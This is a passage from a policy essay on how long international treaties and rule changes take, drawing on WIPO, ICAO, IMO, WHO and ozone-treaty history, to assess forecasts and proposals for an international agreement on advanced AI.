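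The meeting ended after three days without a work plan. Ron Marchant, the head of the British patent office, chaired its close and concluded, "It is not yet the time," according to WIPO's *Patent Law Harmonization* (2006). The next day, WIPO (2006) described the discussions as "very constructive". That autumn the General Assembly scheduled no meeting of the patent committee for the coming year, according to Our World Is Not for Sale, a network of trade campaigners.

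The consensus requirement has kept the broadcasting talks going, because delegates cannot agree to stop them, but it halted the patent committee, which needed a new work plan to continue and could not agree on one.

### One article out of twenty

Film and television performers came much closer to a treaty before their talks failed. WIPO called a diplomatic conference in Geneva in December 2000, and delegates provisionally agreed on 19 of the draft's 20 articles. The remaining article concerned the transfer of an actor's rights to the film's producer. American studios usually acquire those rights by contract, and the United States wanted other countries to recognize the transfer. EU governments did not want a treaty to impose that requirement on their own law, and the conference closed without adopting a treaty.

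The 19 agreed articles then lay unused for more than a decade. In 2011 members agreed on a new version of the missing article, and the Assembly decided to reconvene the conference, which adopted the treaty in Beijing the following year. The compromise lets each country decide whether a performer's rights pass to the producer, subject to any contract to the contrary, so neither side obtained a common rule on the issue that had delayed the treaty for eleven years.

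This history is a reason for caution about the proposed broadcasting treaty, where delegates have also agreed on many articles but remain stuck on a few. Under consensus, one disputed article can hold up the whole draft. The history also suggests that some of the delay was avoidable, because a clause leaving the matter to national law was available in 2000 and governments took years to accept it as better than no treaty.

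### A text after twenty-five years

The main questions in the talks on genetic resources were whether patent applicants should have to say where their genetic material came from, and what should happen to a patent if its owner had not done so. Developing countries wanted a worldwide disclosure rule, and members finally included one in the treaty they adopted by consensus in 2024.

In *Genetic Resources and Traditional Knowledge Treaty*, Wend Wendland, a director at WIPO for many years until 2025, writes that the treaty took 25 years to reach adoption. He regards it as a historic success and has no doubt that it will enter into force, which makes his criticism of it more credible. He writes that the treaty is "silent, vague or ambiguous on some key elements", as texts adopted by consensus often are. About 35 countries and regions already have their own disclosure rules, which the treaty was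 meant to bring closer together. Wendland warns that parties may interpret its unclear passages differently and leave the rules as fragmented as before.

Counting only the years to adoption can understate how long a treaty takes. Delegates can shorten a negotiation by leaving out the hardest questions, but governments then have to answer them later, in their own laws or in another committee. Opposition has already resumed in the working group for the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), where members discussed whether to make room in international applications for the genetic resources treaty's new disclosure rule. Izquierdo, Misto and Jawara report in *WIPO Debate Stalls Over Including the Genetic Resources Treaty in the PCT* that Brazil appealed against a ruling by the chair, and that the session was suspended indefinitely because too few members were present for a vote. Open AIR says the United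 States leads the opposition to amending the PCT.

The instructions for 2026 and 2027 on traditional knowledge and folklore, the subjects left over from the same talks, call for an agreement "without prejudging the nature of outcome(s)", so members have not decided whether they are writing binding rules. Open AIR accuses some members of delaying the work with information sessions and requests for studies. Motives are hard to prove, and some members may simply want the studies. But the talks on copyright exceptions also turned to information sessions after 2018, and in both cases members could keep meeting without negotiating text.

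### Did anyone care enough to hurry?

Defenders of international rule-making can reply that these were minor subjects, since few voters have a view on who may record a television signal. A government that treated AI as an emergency might give its delegates better instructions and a shorter deadline.

Some of the governments involved did treat the subjects as priorities. Japan told the copyright committee in May 2026 that broadcasting "should be given the top priority". Delegates at the previous session had negotiated their conclusions into the early hours, according to the Geneva Centre on Knowledge Governance's *WIPO SCCR 47 Ends with Some Progress After Another Late Night*. On patents, Balasubramaniam (2006), an observer in Geneva, wrote of "assiduous efforts" by the United States, Japan and the EU to conclude the treaty. Those three had most of the world's large patent offices and strong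 commercial reasons to finish, but they failed to conclude it.

The reply is stronger on whether governments could wait than on whether they cared about the subject. None of the governments in these negotiations faced losses that grew with each year without a treaty. KEI argues that broadcasters could have had a treaty against signal theft at any time in the past two decades if they had given up rights over recordings. KEI is a party to the dispute, but the single right that the United States offered in 2026 suggests that a narrow treaty was at least conceivable. The treaty's supporters preferred to wait for a broad one, and they could do so because broadcasters already use encryption and passwords and are protected by national law. Patent offices likewise kept granting patents without a common rule, and studios kept making films.

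AI could be different if governments come to fear the consequences of delay, and Leicht's crisis deals depend on that possibility. But higher stakes also make concessions harder, since a state that believes AI will decide its military or economic position has more to lose by accepting limits. The closest existing test is the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. These weapons are widely regarded as a serious issue, and governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Because that forum also decides by consensus, the effect of high stakes cannot be separated from that of the procedure.

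## The view that states can agree within a few years

Governments have written binding treaties in months, and WIPO members have finished some within about five years. People who expect international AI rules within a few years can cite such examples.

| Agreement | Talks began | Adopted | Time to adoption | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | after the accident of 26 April 1986 | September 1986 | 5 months | October 1986 |
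| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | September 1997 | 11 months | March 1999 |
| UN climate convention | February 1991 | May 1992 | 15 months | March 1994 |
| Marrakesh Treaty | May 2009 | June 2013 | 4 years 1 month | September 2016 |
| WIPO's two internet treaties | November 1991 | December 1996 | 5 years 1 month | March and May 2002 |

### Five months after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and Sweden detected the fallout before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Five months later the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, adopted a convention requiring states to warn one another of nuclear accidents whose fallout could cross a border. At the same session they adopted another on emergency assistance. The work had taken only four months, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported,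 and most countries with nuclear power plants promised to observe the warning rules before they became law.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. Three states consented on the day it opened for signature, and it entered into force about thirty days later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's reference page on the convention lists 136 parties.

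Fear of another accident explains part of the speed, and the modesty of the duty explains much of the rest. The duty to report requires nothing of a government until it has an accident. The convention does not regulate how reactors are run, and it does not cover nuclear weapons. Many governments objected to the omission of weapons, so the five states with declared arsenals separately promised to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour. The negotiators could also start from non-binding guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

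After Chernobyl, governments took five months to agree on a duty to report nuclear accidents, but eight years, until 1994, to adopt a binding convention on operating reactors safely. They might agree to report serious AI incidents about as quickly as they did nuclear accidents. Limits on what companies may build have more in common with the reactor safety convention.

### Climate and landmines

Governments negotiated the climate convention in 15 months, while the Law of the Sea talks had taken a decade. They had a deadline, because heads of government were due to sign it in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. They also settled for a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties, creates institutions and leaves the details to later protocols. Parties had to report their emissions, and rich countries accepted the aim of returning theirs to 1990 levels, in wording too loose to enforce.

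Binding limits on emissions came with the Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997. It entered into force in February 2005, fourteen years after climate talks began, and the United States never ratified it. The 1992 climate convention, which was agreed quickly, was still worth having because it gave governments a secretariat, a reporting system and a yearly conference for negotiating the rest. Someone who wants an AI treaty soon could reasonably accept a similar convention, as long as binding limits can wait.

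The Mine Ban Treaty banned mines outright from the start. Six non-governmental organizations had launched the campaign for it in 1992, when most governments called landmines key to their military operations. By 1996 governments had revised the UN's rules on mines in a forum that worked by consensus, but the result fell well short of a ban. That October Canada hosted a conference for states that wanted to go further, and its foreign minister challenged them to come back in a year to sign a ban.

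According to the Quaker United Nations Office (QUNO), which assisted the talks, only states that supported a total ban on anti-personnel mines could negotiate, while others could attend as observers. A group of medium-sized countries led the work, and South Africa, which chaired the final round in Oslo, resisted attempts to weaken the text. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

QUNO counts this as one year of formal negotiation, which leaves out the four years that campaigners had already spent persuading governments. Because the conference was open only to willing states, it was hard to block, but it could not bind other states, and the United States, Russia and China have stayed out. Even so, QUNO credits the treaty with massively reducing mine production and trade, and with a large fall in the number of victims each year.

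### The internet treaties

The 1996 treaties on authors' and musicians' rights online are the best evidence that WIPO's members can agree quickly. The members of the Berne Convention agreed in 1989 to look at an update, and experts first met in November 1991. Governments deliberately kept progress slow for the next few years because they did not want to interfere with the talks on TRIPS, the intellectual-property agreement of the new World Trade Organization, according to Ficsor (2003), in *The International Protection of Copyright and Related Rights*. They sped up the work at WIPO once they had finished TRIPS.

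Until December 1994 the experts had discussed papers by WIPO's secretariat. Then they had the Director General ask governments for their own proposals, and twelve delegations, counting the European Community as one, responded. In February 1996 the experts recommended a conference for that December and told their chairman, Jukka Liedes of Finland, to write the draft texts himself. He wrote three draft treaties because delegates had not agreed on how many they wanted. One of them, WIPO's *Basic Proposal for the Substantive Provisions of the Treaty on Certain Questions* (1996), is dated 30 August.

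The part about the internet took only about 15 months. The United States raised the subject in September 1995, when it released a policy paper in Washington and Geneva on the same day. The US government was in a hurry because a bill with the same content was stuck in Congress, where libraries, educators, electronics makers and telephone companies wanted major changes.

Bruce Lehman, who led the American delegation, said openly that a treaty would give the administration a "second bite of the apple". The remark appears in *Summary of International Copyright and IP Activities* (Jaszi, 2001), which Jaszi, a law professor, wrote before the 1996 conference. Jaszi warned that the losers at home might block ratification and embarrass the country, but Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998 to carry out the treaties, and the United States ratified them the next year. A powerful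 government with a domestic reason to want a treaty had pushed the others to agree by a set date.

Delegates met the deadline by dropping proposals that were not ready. They adopted two of Liedes's three drafts and never discussed the substance of the third, on databases. According to the Congressional Research Service (1998), time had run out, and many countries complained that the preparation had been too short for an informed decision. The conference also gave up on a tighter definition of what counts as copying in a computer network. Third World Network reported that week that internet access providers had opposed the definition because it could have made them liable for their customers' infringements.

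Delegates also postponed the rights of film and television performers. *The WIPO "Internet" Treaties* (1997) records that the conference asked for a treaty on them by the end of 1998. States adopted the Beijing Treaty fourteen years after that deadline. Governments settled the subjects on which they were close to agreement within five years, but not the two they postponed.

### Books for blind readers

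No great power supported the Marrakesh Treaty at the start. Its supporters had to persuade the United States and the EU, which had each offered voluntary licensing schemes instead of a binding treaty. A chapter by Dreyling and Hackett (2022), in *Success for People with Print Disabilities*, describes how they did it from the libraries' perspective.

In the United States, campaigners pointed out that American law had allowed organizations to make accessible copies since 1996, so the government was opposing internationally something it already permitted. They lobbied the new Obama administration, which softened its position in December 2009. In Europe they worked through the European Parliament. Its members summoned the commissioner responsible, Michel Barnier, and then passed a resolution in favour of a treaty, after which the Commission gave way.

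Meanwhile, publishers and blind people's groups were meeting in a WIPO forum to arrange voluntary access to books. In February 2011 the World Blind Union stopped taking part in the forum's main project because some organizations were presenting it as a substitute for a treaty. If the Union had stayed, governments that disliked the treaty would have had a respectable reason to wait.

The treaty's scope was also small, and it shrank during the negotiations. The final text covers books and other printed matter but not films. Shortly before the final conference, a campaigner complained in HuffPost that copyright lobbies had succeeded in narrowing the scope. The publishers' deeper fear was that a first treaty on users' rights would lead to others for libraries, or even to weaker patents, which helps explain why such a modest text took four years.

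Halfway through the Marrakesh conference, some delegates still doubted that they would finish. Martin Moscoso, the head of Peru's copyright office, ran the informal talks. He told Saez (2013, *How The Main Issues Of The Marrakesh Treaty For The Blind*) that the mood changed when delegations stopped defending their own wording and began to treat one another's concerns as legitimate.

The hardest dispute was over exporting accessible copies. Some governments wanted to make exports depend on whether an accessible edition was already on sale, and many others refused. Moscoso's group instead protected publishers with the three-step test, an older rule that allows copyright exceptions only in special cases, and only if they neither conflict with a work's normal sale nor unreasonably harm its author. The negotiators agreed on separate terms for countries bound by the test under different treaties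 and for countries not bound by it. They could then drop the condition on exports and leave it as an option in national law. They settled a dispute over translation with a footnote that left the existing rules unchanged.

Even this success ran late. Under a timetable put to WIPO's copyright committee in 2010, the decision to call a conference was due in September 2011, but it came fifteen months later. Counted from 1977, when organizations for the blind first raised the problem at WIPO, the Marrakesh Treaty took 36 years rather than four. A working group produced model exceptions in 1982, but they had little effect on national laws, and librarians and the World Blind Union called for a treaty in 2001.

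### A forecast of four years

Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, applied this kind of history to AI in 2023. He asked how long it would take the United States and China to agree to ban training AI systems likely to be both powerful and out of human control. Under the agreement, inspectors and devices on the chips would check compliance, and members would keep advanced chips from non-members.

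The period in Guest's forecast starts only once policy elites and the public in both countries are alarmed enough about extreme risks to make very costly measures politically possible. He thought it about 90 per cent likely that such an agreement would need alarmed elites in at least one of the two countries.

He estimated the length of the talks by averaging five groups of past agreements, weighting each group by how much he thought it resembled the AI case. The last column multiplies each group's weight by its mean.

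| Group of agreements | Weight | Mean length in years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on major classes of nuclear weapon | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Those among them that concerned security and that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
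| Weighted average | 100% | | 4.54 |

The sum matches the 4.5 years that Guest published. His choice of weights hardly matters, since equal weights would give 4.6. Removing the safeguards agreements, which supply two-fifths of the total, lowers the average to 3.3 years.

Guest then lowered the 4.5-year estimate to about four years, with a 90 per cent interval from two to eight. He did so mainly because he expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than the leaders in his historical cases. He also thought that AI might help negotiators find compromises and that specialists could prepare texts in advance. As reasons for a longer estimate, he noted that AI is harder to inspect than missiles, that new international agreements have become rarer since the Cold War, and that even frightened governments might stall while they learned which safety measures work.

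Guest separately estimated a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would agree among themselves on what to seek and, if they did, a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow. Together these give about a 40 per cent chance of reaching serious talks, by which he meant talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe or a loss of human control came first. He assumed that the alarm had already happened and that at least ten full-time specialists were pushing for the agreement.

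The four-year estimate has to be read together with the 40 per cent chance that the two countries agree at all. Guest pictured the length of the talks as a roughly lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late finishes. Combining that curve with his interval and the 40 per cent gives a chance of about 10 per cent that the countries have signed three years after the alarm, 20 per cent after four years and 38 per cent after eight. So even on the forecast most favourable to speed, an agreement within four years of the alarm is unlikely.

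### What the average leaves out

Guest gives half the weight to one dataset, which Gilligan and Simonelli introduced in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*. For 170 agreements, it records how long the talks lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli 2011) studies 168 agreements. The dataset covers only talks that ended in agreement.

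Guest knew this and looked hard for data on how often proposed agreements come about, but found none. He allowed for the risk of failure in his 40 per cent estimate, which he set by judgement. His averages still leave out unfinished talks, and including those at WIPO more than doubled the median.

Guest's figures also leave out the earliest years, which he called a limitation. He counted his multilateral groups from the first written proposal and his arms-control groups from the start of formal talks. Counted this way, the Marrakesh Treaty took four years and the Mine Ban Treaty one. He tried to correct for the missing years by starting his own forecast at the moment of alarm and assuming that talks would open within months. Chernobyl fits that assumption, but climate change does not, because leading politicians were calling for action by 1988 and formal talks opened only in 1991.

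His slowest group, the richer countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, deserves more attention than he gave it. The treaty requires each country without nuclear weapons to sign an agreement that lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear material, and allows 18 months from the start of talks to bring that agreement into force. The richer countries took 9.4 years on average from joining the treaty, although they had already accepted inspections in principle and the IAEA had a standard text for them to sign. A few very late countries may have pulled the mean up.

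Nuclear inspections are still the closest match to the part of an AI agreement that states would find most intrusive. Guest gave a 70 per cent chance that, within six months of signature, the AI agreement would be fully in force or countries would mostly be following it. If AI inspections started as slowly as nuclear ones, the agreement would rely largely on trust for its first decade.

The agreement he forecast might not be binding, since he gave at least a 40 per cent chance that it would begin as something less formal than a treaty. He expected the United States and its allies to settle terms first and then bargain with China. He saw little hope for a treaty led by other countries, because they could not make the United States or China join. His four-year estimate is therefore for a bargain between two blocs, and a worldwide body on WIPO's model would have more members to satisfy.

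### Drafts since 2023

Guest left open whether an agreement could come in time to matter. A later forecast used his four-year estimate unchanged and put the chance that there would be enough time at 40 per cent or more, although its writer had first guessed that the talks would take only one to two years.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a complete treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Clusters of more than 16 advanced chips could operate only in monitored buildings. The United States and China would start as the only members of a governing council, partly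 because a small council can change the rules faster.

The draft would strictly limit the computation used to train AI models. By its own figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about four times the permitted amount to train its R1 model. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, so as of late 2025 the period Guest estimates had not begun.

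A ready text may save some time once states are willing to agree. The IAEA had its guidelines on file when Chernobyl exploded. The World Blind Union also had a draft ready in 2008, but it had to wait for the United States and the EU to change their minds.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses how such an agreement should end. He assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, which amounts to Guest's condition. He recommends limits that last for a fixed period, during which a new organization works out when it would be safe to relax them. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave earlier on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre, so members would have time to react if an outsider began to catch up.

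An end date might also make an agreement quicker to negotiate. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, compared a random sample of agreements and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Governments have less reason to fight over terms that will lapse. But they may also choose end dates for subjects that are easier to agree on, so the end date probably doesn't explain the whole difference. An AI agreement that expired after a few years could be quicker to negotiate than WIPO's treaties, which have no end date, though its members would have to negotiate again when it expired.

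## The view that standing bodies can bind states without new treaties

Some international bodies can update their rules without negotiating a new treaty, because members agree when they join to a procedure that makes later rules binding on them. People encouraged by these examples argue that founding the body is the slow step, and that binding rules can then follow in one to three years.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted such a procedure after the ordinary one failed. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six amendments to SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. Each needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none received it, according to IMO's *Conventions*. In 1974 governments wrote a new SOLAS that contained all six. Amendments to its technical parts now take effect on a set date unless enough parties object, usually within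 18 to 24 months.

IMO still needs positive acceptance to change its own founding treaty, which shows how much the procedure matters. An amendment adopted in 1993 entered into force in 2002, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, and one adopted in 1991 entered into force in 2008.

### Five procedures

| Body and rules | Vote needed to adopt | How a state can refuse | Usual delay after adoption |
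|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO: Regulations under the Patent Cooperation Treaty | three-quarters of votes cast; a few rules need unanimity | no general right, but some amendments let a patent office follow conflicting national law | about a year |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO): annexes to its founding convention | two-thirds of the 36-member Council | a majority of all member states can disapprove; any one state can notify a difference | 4 months to take effect, about 8 to apply |
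| IMO: technical annexes to its safety and pollution treaties | two-thirds of the parties present and voting | a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, can block; a lone objector stays outside the rule | 18 to 24 months |
| World Health Organization (WHO): International Health Regulations | simple majority of the Health Assembly | any state can reject the change, or enter a reservation, within 10 months of notice | 12 months from notice |
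| International Telecommunication Union (ITU): Radio Regulations | majority at a world conference | reservation on signing, or refusal within 36 months of entry into force | about a year |

WIPO's members already have a fast procedure, but only for running one service, the international patent application system. The Patent Cooperation Treaty leaves details such as forms, fees and languages to its Regulations, which an Assembly of the parties can amend, and amendments bind all the parties. In July 2024 the Assembly changed the rules on the languages in which WIPO may write to applicants, with effect from 1 July 2025, according to WIPO (2024). In February 2026 a committee recommended a new framework for the offices that search and examine international applications. The Assembly approved it that July, as WIPO's *PCT Assembly Approves Modernized International Search and Examination Framework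 for Users* reports, and the related amendments take effect in January 2028.

The Assembly can amend some time limits in the treaty itself if no member votes against the change. In October 2001 it gave applicants 30 months instead of 20 before they had to pursue a patent country by country, and the change took effect six months later. Some countries kept the old limit for a while because their own laws set it.

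Governments that need decades to agree on new patent law can thus agree within a year or two on how to process applications. They move more slowly when a proposal raises policy questions. The same working group that prepares these amendments broke up over the disclosure of genetic resources.

ICAO has much broader powers. Its annexes and related procedures contain more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on matters from pilots' licences to runway markings. Only the standards bind, and a state that cannot or will not follow one must notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO says a proposal typically takes about two years to be adopted. The Council then sends the amendment to all members, who have about four months to disapprove. In more than 70 years, a majority has never disapproved an amendment, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

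That clean record is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a government that dislikes a standard can notify a difference on its own and so has no reason to persuade a hundred others to oppose the text.

The ITU's Radio Regulations divide the radio spectrum among uses such as broadcasting, satellites and mobile phones. Member states revise them at a conference every three or four years and try to reach consensus. The 2023 conference in Dubai finished in December, and most of its changes took effect in January 2025. A state that says nothing for 36 months after that is treated as having consented. Each conference sets the agenda for the next, so a proposed change waits longer to be considered than it does to take effect once adopted. Governments accept this system partly because a country that ignores it suffers interference on its own frequencies.

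### An aircraft-tracking rule

On 8 March 2014 Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared between Kuala Lumpur and Beijing with 239 people on board. No worldwide rule then required airlines to know where their aircraft were over the open ocean. ICAO's response had an obvious cause and met little opposition, so it is a good test of how fast the procedure can go.

| Date | Step | Time since the loss |
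|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2014 | MH370 disappears | |
| 3 February 2015 | a conference of member states recommends a standard | 11 months |
| November 2015 | the Council adopts it | 20 months |
| March 2016 | it takes effect, after the deadline for disapproval | 2 years |
| 8 November 2018 | states must apply it | 4 years 8 months |

The rule requires airlines to track their larger passenger aircraft at least every 15 minutes over oceanic areas, but lets them choose the technology. ICAO (2015) promised an expedited process. AIN's *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting* (2015) gives the dates the rule took effect and became applicable. It became applicable three years after adoption, much longer than ICAO's usual eight months, although most major airlines could already comply by 2018, according to Aviation Today (2018).

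The standard also binds states rather than airlines, so each country's regulator had to write it into national rules. Two days before the deadline, China, Malaysia, Singapore and the European regulators had done so, but the American regulator had published nothing. ICAO later postponed a more demanding requirement, originally scheduled for January 2021, that new aircraft report their position every minute when in distress.

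Other ICAO rules have taken about as long. A conference in 2010 recommended a single annex on safety management, mostly to gather standards that already existed in six other annexes. According to ICAO, the Council adopted it in February 2013 and it applied from that November. According to a paper submitted to ICAO's Assembly, some states notify differences only because they expect to miss the applicability date. It takes roughly one to three years to get from a formal proposal to a formally binding rule. Including the time needed to change national law, the total is closer to four or five years, which is still much faster than WIPO's treaties.

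### The ozone treaties

A framework convention can build a similar procedure into a treaty about a new problem. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to research and "appropriate measures" but did not limit any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Talks on a protocol that would set limits began in December 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol nine months later. The convention entered into force in September 1988 and the protocol in January 1989.

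The first version of the protocol was modest. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed at the start, and they agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and foam, over about 12 years. Its drafters had expected to learn more, so they separated two kinds of change:

- An adjustment alters the size or timing of cuts in chemicals that the protocol already lists. Parties try for consensus and can fall back on a two-thirds vote, which must include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. It binds every party six months after formal notice, and a party that objects can escape it only by leaving the protocol.
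- An amendment adds chemicals or institutions. It needs ratification and binds only the states that ratify.

The parties used both procedures at their London meeting on 29 June 1990. The adjustment replaced the required halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and it was binding by March 1991, eight months after the meeting. The amendment, which added other chemicals and a fund for developing countries, took 25 months to enter into force, in August 1992.

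The gap in speed between adjustments and amendments later widened. In 2007 Micronesia and its allies campaigned to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs, and won an adjustment in about six months. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed cutting HFCs, the next set of replacements, which warm the climate but do not deplete the ozone layer. HFCs were not on the Montreal Protocol's list of controlled substances, so the parties needed an amendment. They adopted it in Kigali in 2016, it entered into force in 2019, and the United States ratified it in 2022.

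An AI treaty could use the same division. A ceiling on the computation used to train a model is a number, like the permitted tonnage of a gas, and members could let a council raise or lower it. This would matter a good deal because a sensible limit may be out of date a year later. But a danger unrelated to the size of training runs would require a slow amendment, as HFCs did.

### A framework convention for AI

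Villalobos and Maas, researchers at the think tank Institute for Law & AI, argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a framework convention may be the most workable treaty for AI. They compare it with what they call the piecemeal approach, in which states write a separate, detailed treaty for each problem without setting up institutions or procedures to handle the next one.

Their main argument is that a framework convention could keep rival blocs from writing separate AI treaties. If present trends continue, they expect the United States and its allies to write one treaty on the safety of AI models, with duties light enough to protect their lead. China might then lead a group of poorer countries into another, with strong duties to share the benefits of AI. A framework convention could cover both subjects in general terms that neither side has to reject, and leave the details to protocols,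 such as one on testing models. States would also know they had a seat in the later talks.

They also argue that nobody yet knows how capable AI systems will become or which safety measures work. Because multilateral treaties are very hard to amend, a detailed treaty written now could fix early guesses in law for decades. A framework would let states write the detailed rules when they know more. Meanwhile, a regular conference of the parties could fill some of the gaps, and ambitious governments could go further at home.

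Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that some governments will treat the vague minimum as all they need to do, and that protocols can take a very long time, as their own figures show.

| Framework convention | Protocol or later agreement | Years between the two entering into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone (1985) | Montreal Protocol | under 1 |
| Climate change (1992) | Kyoto Protocol | 11 |
| Climate change (1992) | Paris Agreement | 22 |
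| Biological diversity (1992) | Cartagena Protocol, on genetically modified organisms | 10 |
| Biological diversity (1992) | Nagoya Protocol, on sharing the benefits of genetic resources | 21 |

The speed of the ozone treaties is an exception. To explain why the process is usually slower, Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments choose a framework when they are already at a stalemate, so the dispute carries over into the protocols.

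The proposed remedy is a hybrid convention that would set detailed duties where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. It would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Verification would start at once, and members could make access to their markets or to the benefits of AI depend on compliance.

Some of this would bring back the difficulty that a framework is meant to avoid. Villalobos and Maas think states might already accept bans on some highly advanced systems, such as those able to plan over long periods or likely to pursue goals their makers did not intend. They cite a growing view among governments and experts that certain uses should be off limits, along with UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. But a government can vote for such a resolution without giving up anything, so its vote is weak evidence that it would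 accept a ban and inspections. Deadlines for protocols may not help much either, since WIPO's members missed their deadline for the film performers' treaty by fourteen years.

A less prominent suggestion in the chapter looks more promising. Villalobos and Maas propose that if states will not agree on full verification, the conference of the parties could develop a basic system without a new protocol. This resembles the adjustments under the Montreal Protocol, which did more than the two-step structure to keep the ozone rules up to date.

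### A right to refuse

WHO's founding treaty lets its Health Assembly adopt regulations in a few fields, including quarantine. These regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time. The current International Health Regulations, adopted in 2005, require governments to report outbreaks that could spread abroad.

After the first years of COVID-19, many governments wanted to strengthen the International Health Regulations. The United States submitted proposals in January 2022, and by that autumn WHO had received more than 300 from its members. A working group met from November 2022, and on 1 June 2024 the World Health Assembly adopted a package of amendments by consensus. They created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the Regulations. WHO formally notified members on 19 September 2024.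 Members had until 19 July 2025 to refuse the amendments, which entered into force on 19 September 2025, three years and eight months after the American proposals. The amendments needed no ratifications, unlike the WHO Pandemic Agreement that members adopted in 2025.

But the United States is not bound by the result. A new administration rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, and said they threatened national sovereignty. It had already given notice that it was leaving WHO, and left in January 2026.

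Even the timetable for amendments depends on states' consent. In 2022 the Assembly shortened the period for refusing future amendments from 18 months to 10, and the wait before they take effect from 24 months to 12. Four countries, including the Netherlands and New Zealand, rejected that change, so the longer periods still applied to them in 2024.

Under tacit acceptance, a government that wants to stay out of an amendment has to object to it. This helps a great deal when governments fail to accept amendments through inattention, as they did with the SOLAS amendments of the 1960s. It does little when a government is determined to refuse, since it can do so with one letter. States probably would not have granted these powers without the right to object. They gave up that right for adjustments under the Montreal Protocol, but only for numbers attached to a list of chemicals that they had already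 agreed to control.

### The shipping-emissions framework

IMO has had greenhouse gases on its agenda since the late 1990s. In 2023 its members set a target of net-zero emissions from international shipping by or around 2050. To reach it, they drafted the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. The money would go to a fund for cleaner shipping, partly to help developing countries.

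The drafters put the framework into an annex of MARPOL, IMO's main treaty on pollution from ships, so that tacit acceptance would apply. Under MARPOL the period for objections lasts at least ten months, and an accepted amendment enters into force six months later. That allowed a tight plan, with approval in April 2025, adoption in October and entry into force late in 2027.

IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft in April by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The United States stayed away from that meeting. Over the summer it campaigned against the framework and, as Bloomberg (2025) reported, threatened governments with port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs.

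At the October session, opponents challenged the procedure itself. The United States proposed explicit acceptance, under which the framework would bind no state until enough states had formally opted in. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, explains that the text contained fixed dates beginning as soon as the 16 months were over, and that explicit acceptance could have delayed entry into force beyond those dates or prevented it altogether.

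The committee came close to voting on the question, but Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Riviera, a shipping news service. Greece and Cyprus, which have large fleets, broke with most of the EU and abstained.

The American objection had some merit. A later US submission, quoted by Shipping Telegraph, called tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue". Governments had agreed to let silence count as consent for technical updates, and several had always doubted that MARPOL should include a worldwide charge on emissions. IMO's lawyers had advised that it could if the parties so decided. Supporters could also point to half a century of practice. BIMCO was reassured that the committee never voted on the procedure, because this left no precedent for abandoning tacit acceptance.

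Tacit acceptance would have helped the framework only after adoption, which needed the support of two-thirds of the MARPOL parties voting. The 49 states that wanted to continue made up 46 per cent of the votes cast on the adjournment. Some of the 57 states that voted to adjourn may have wanted more time rather than to defeat the framework, and the group of states entitled to vote on adoption was slightly different, but the April majority was clearly no longer secure.

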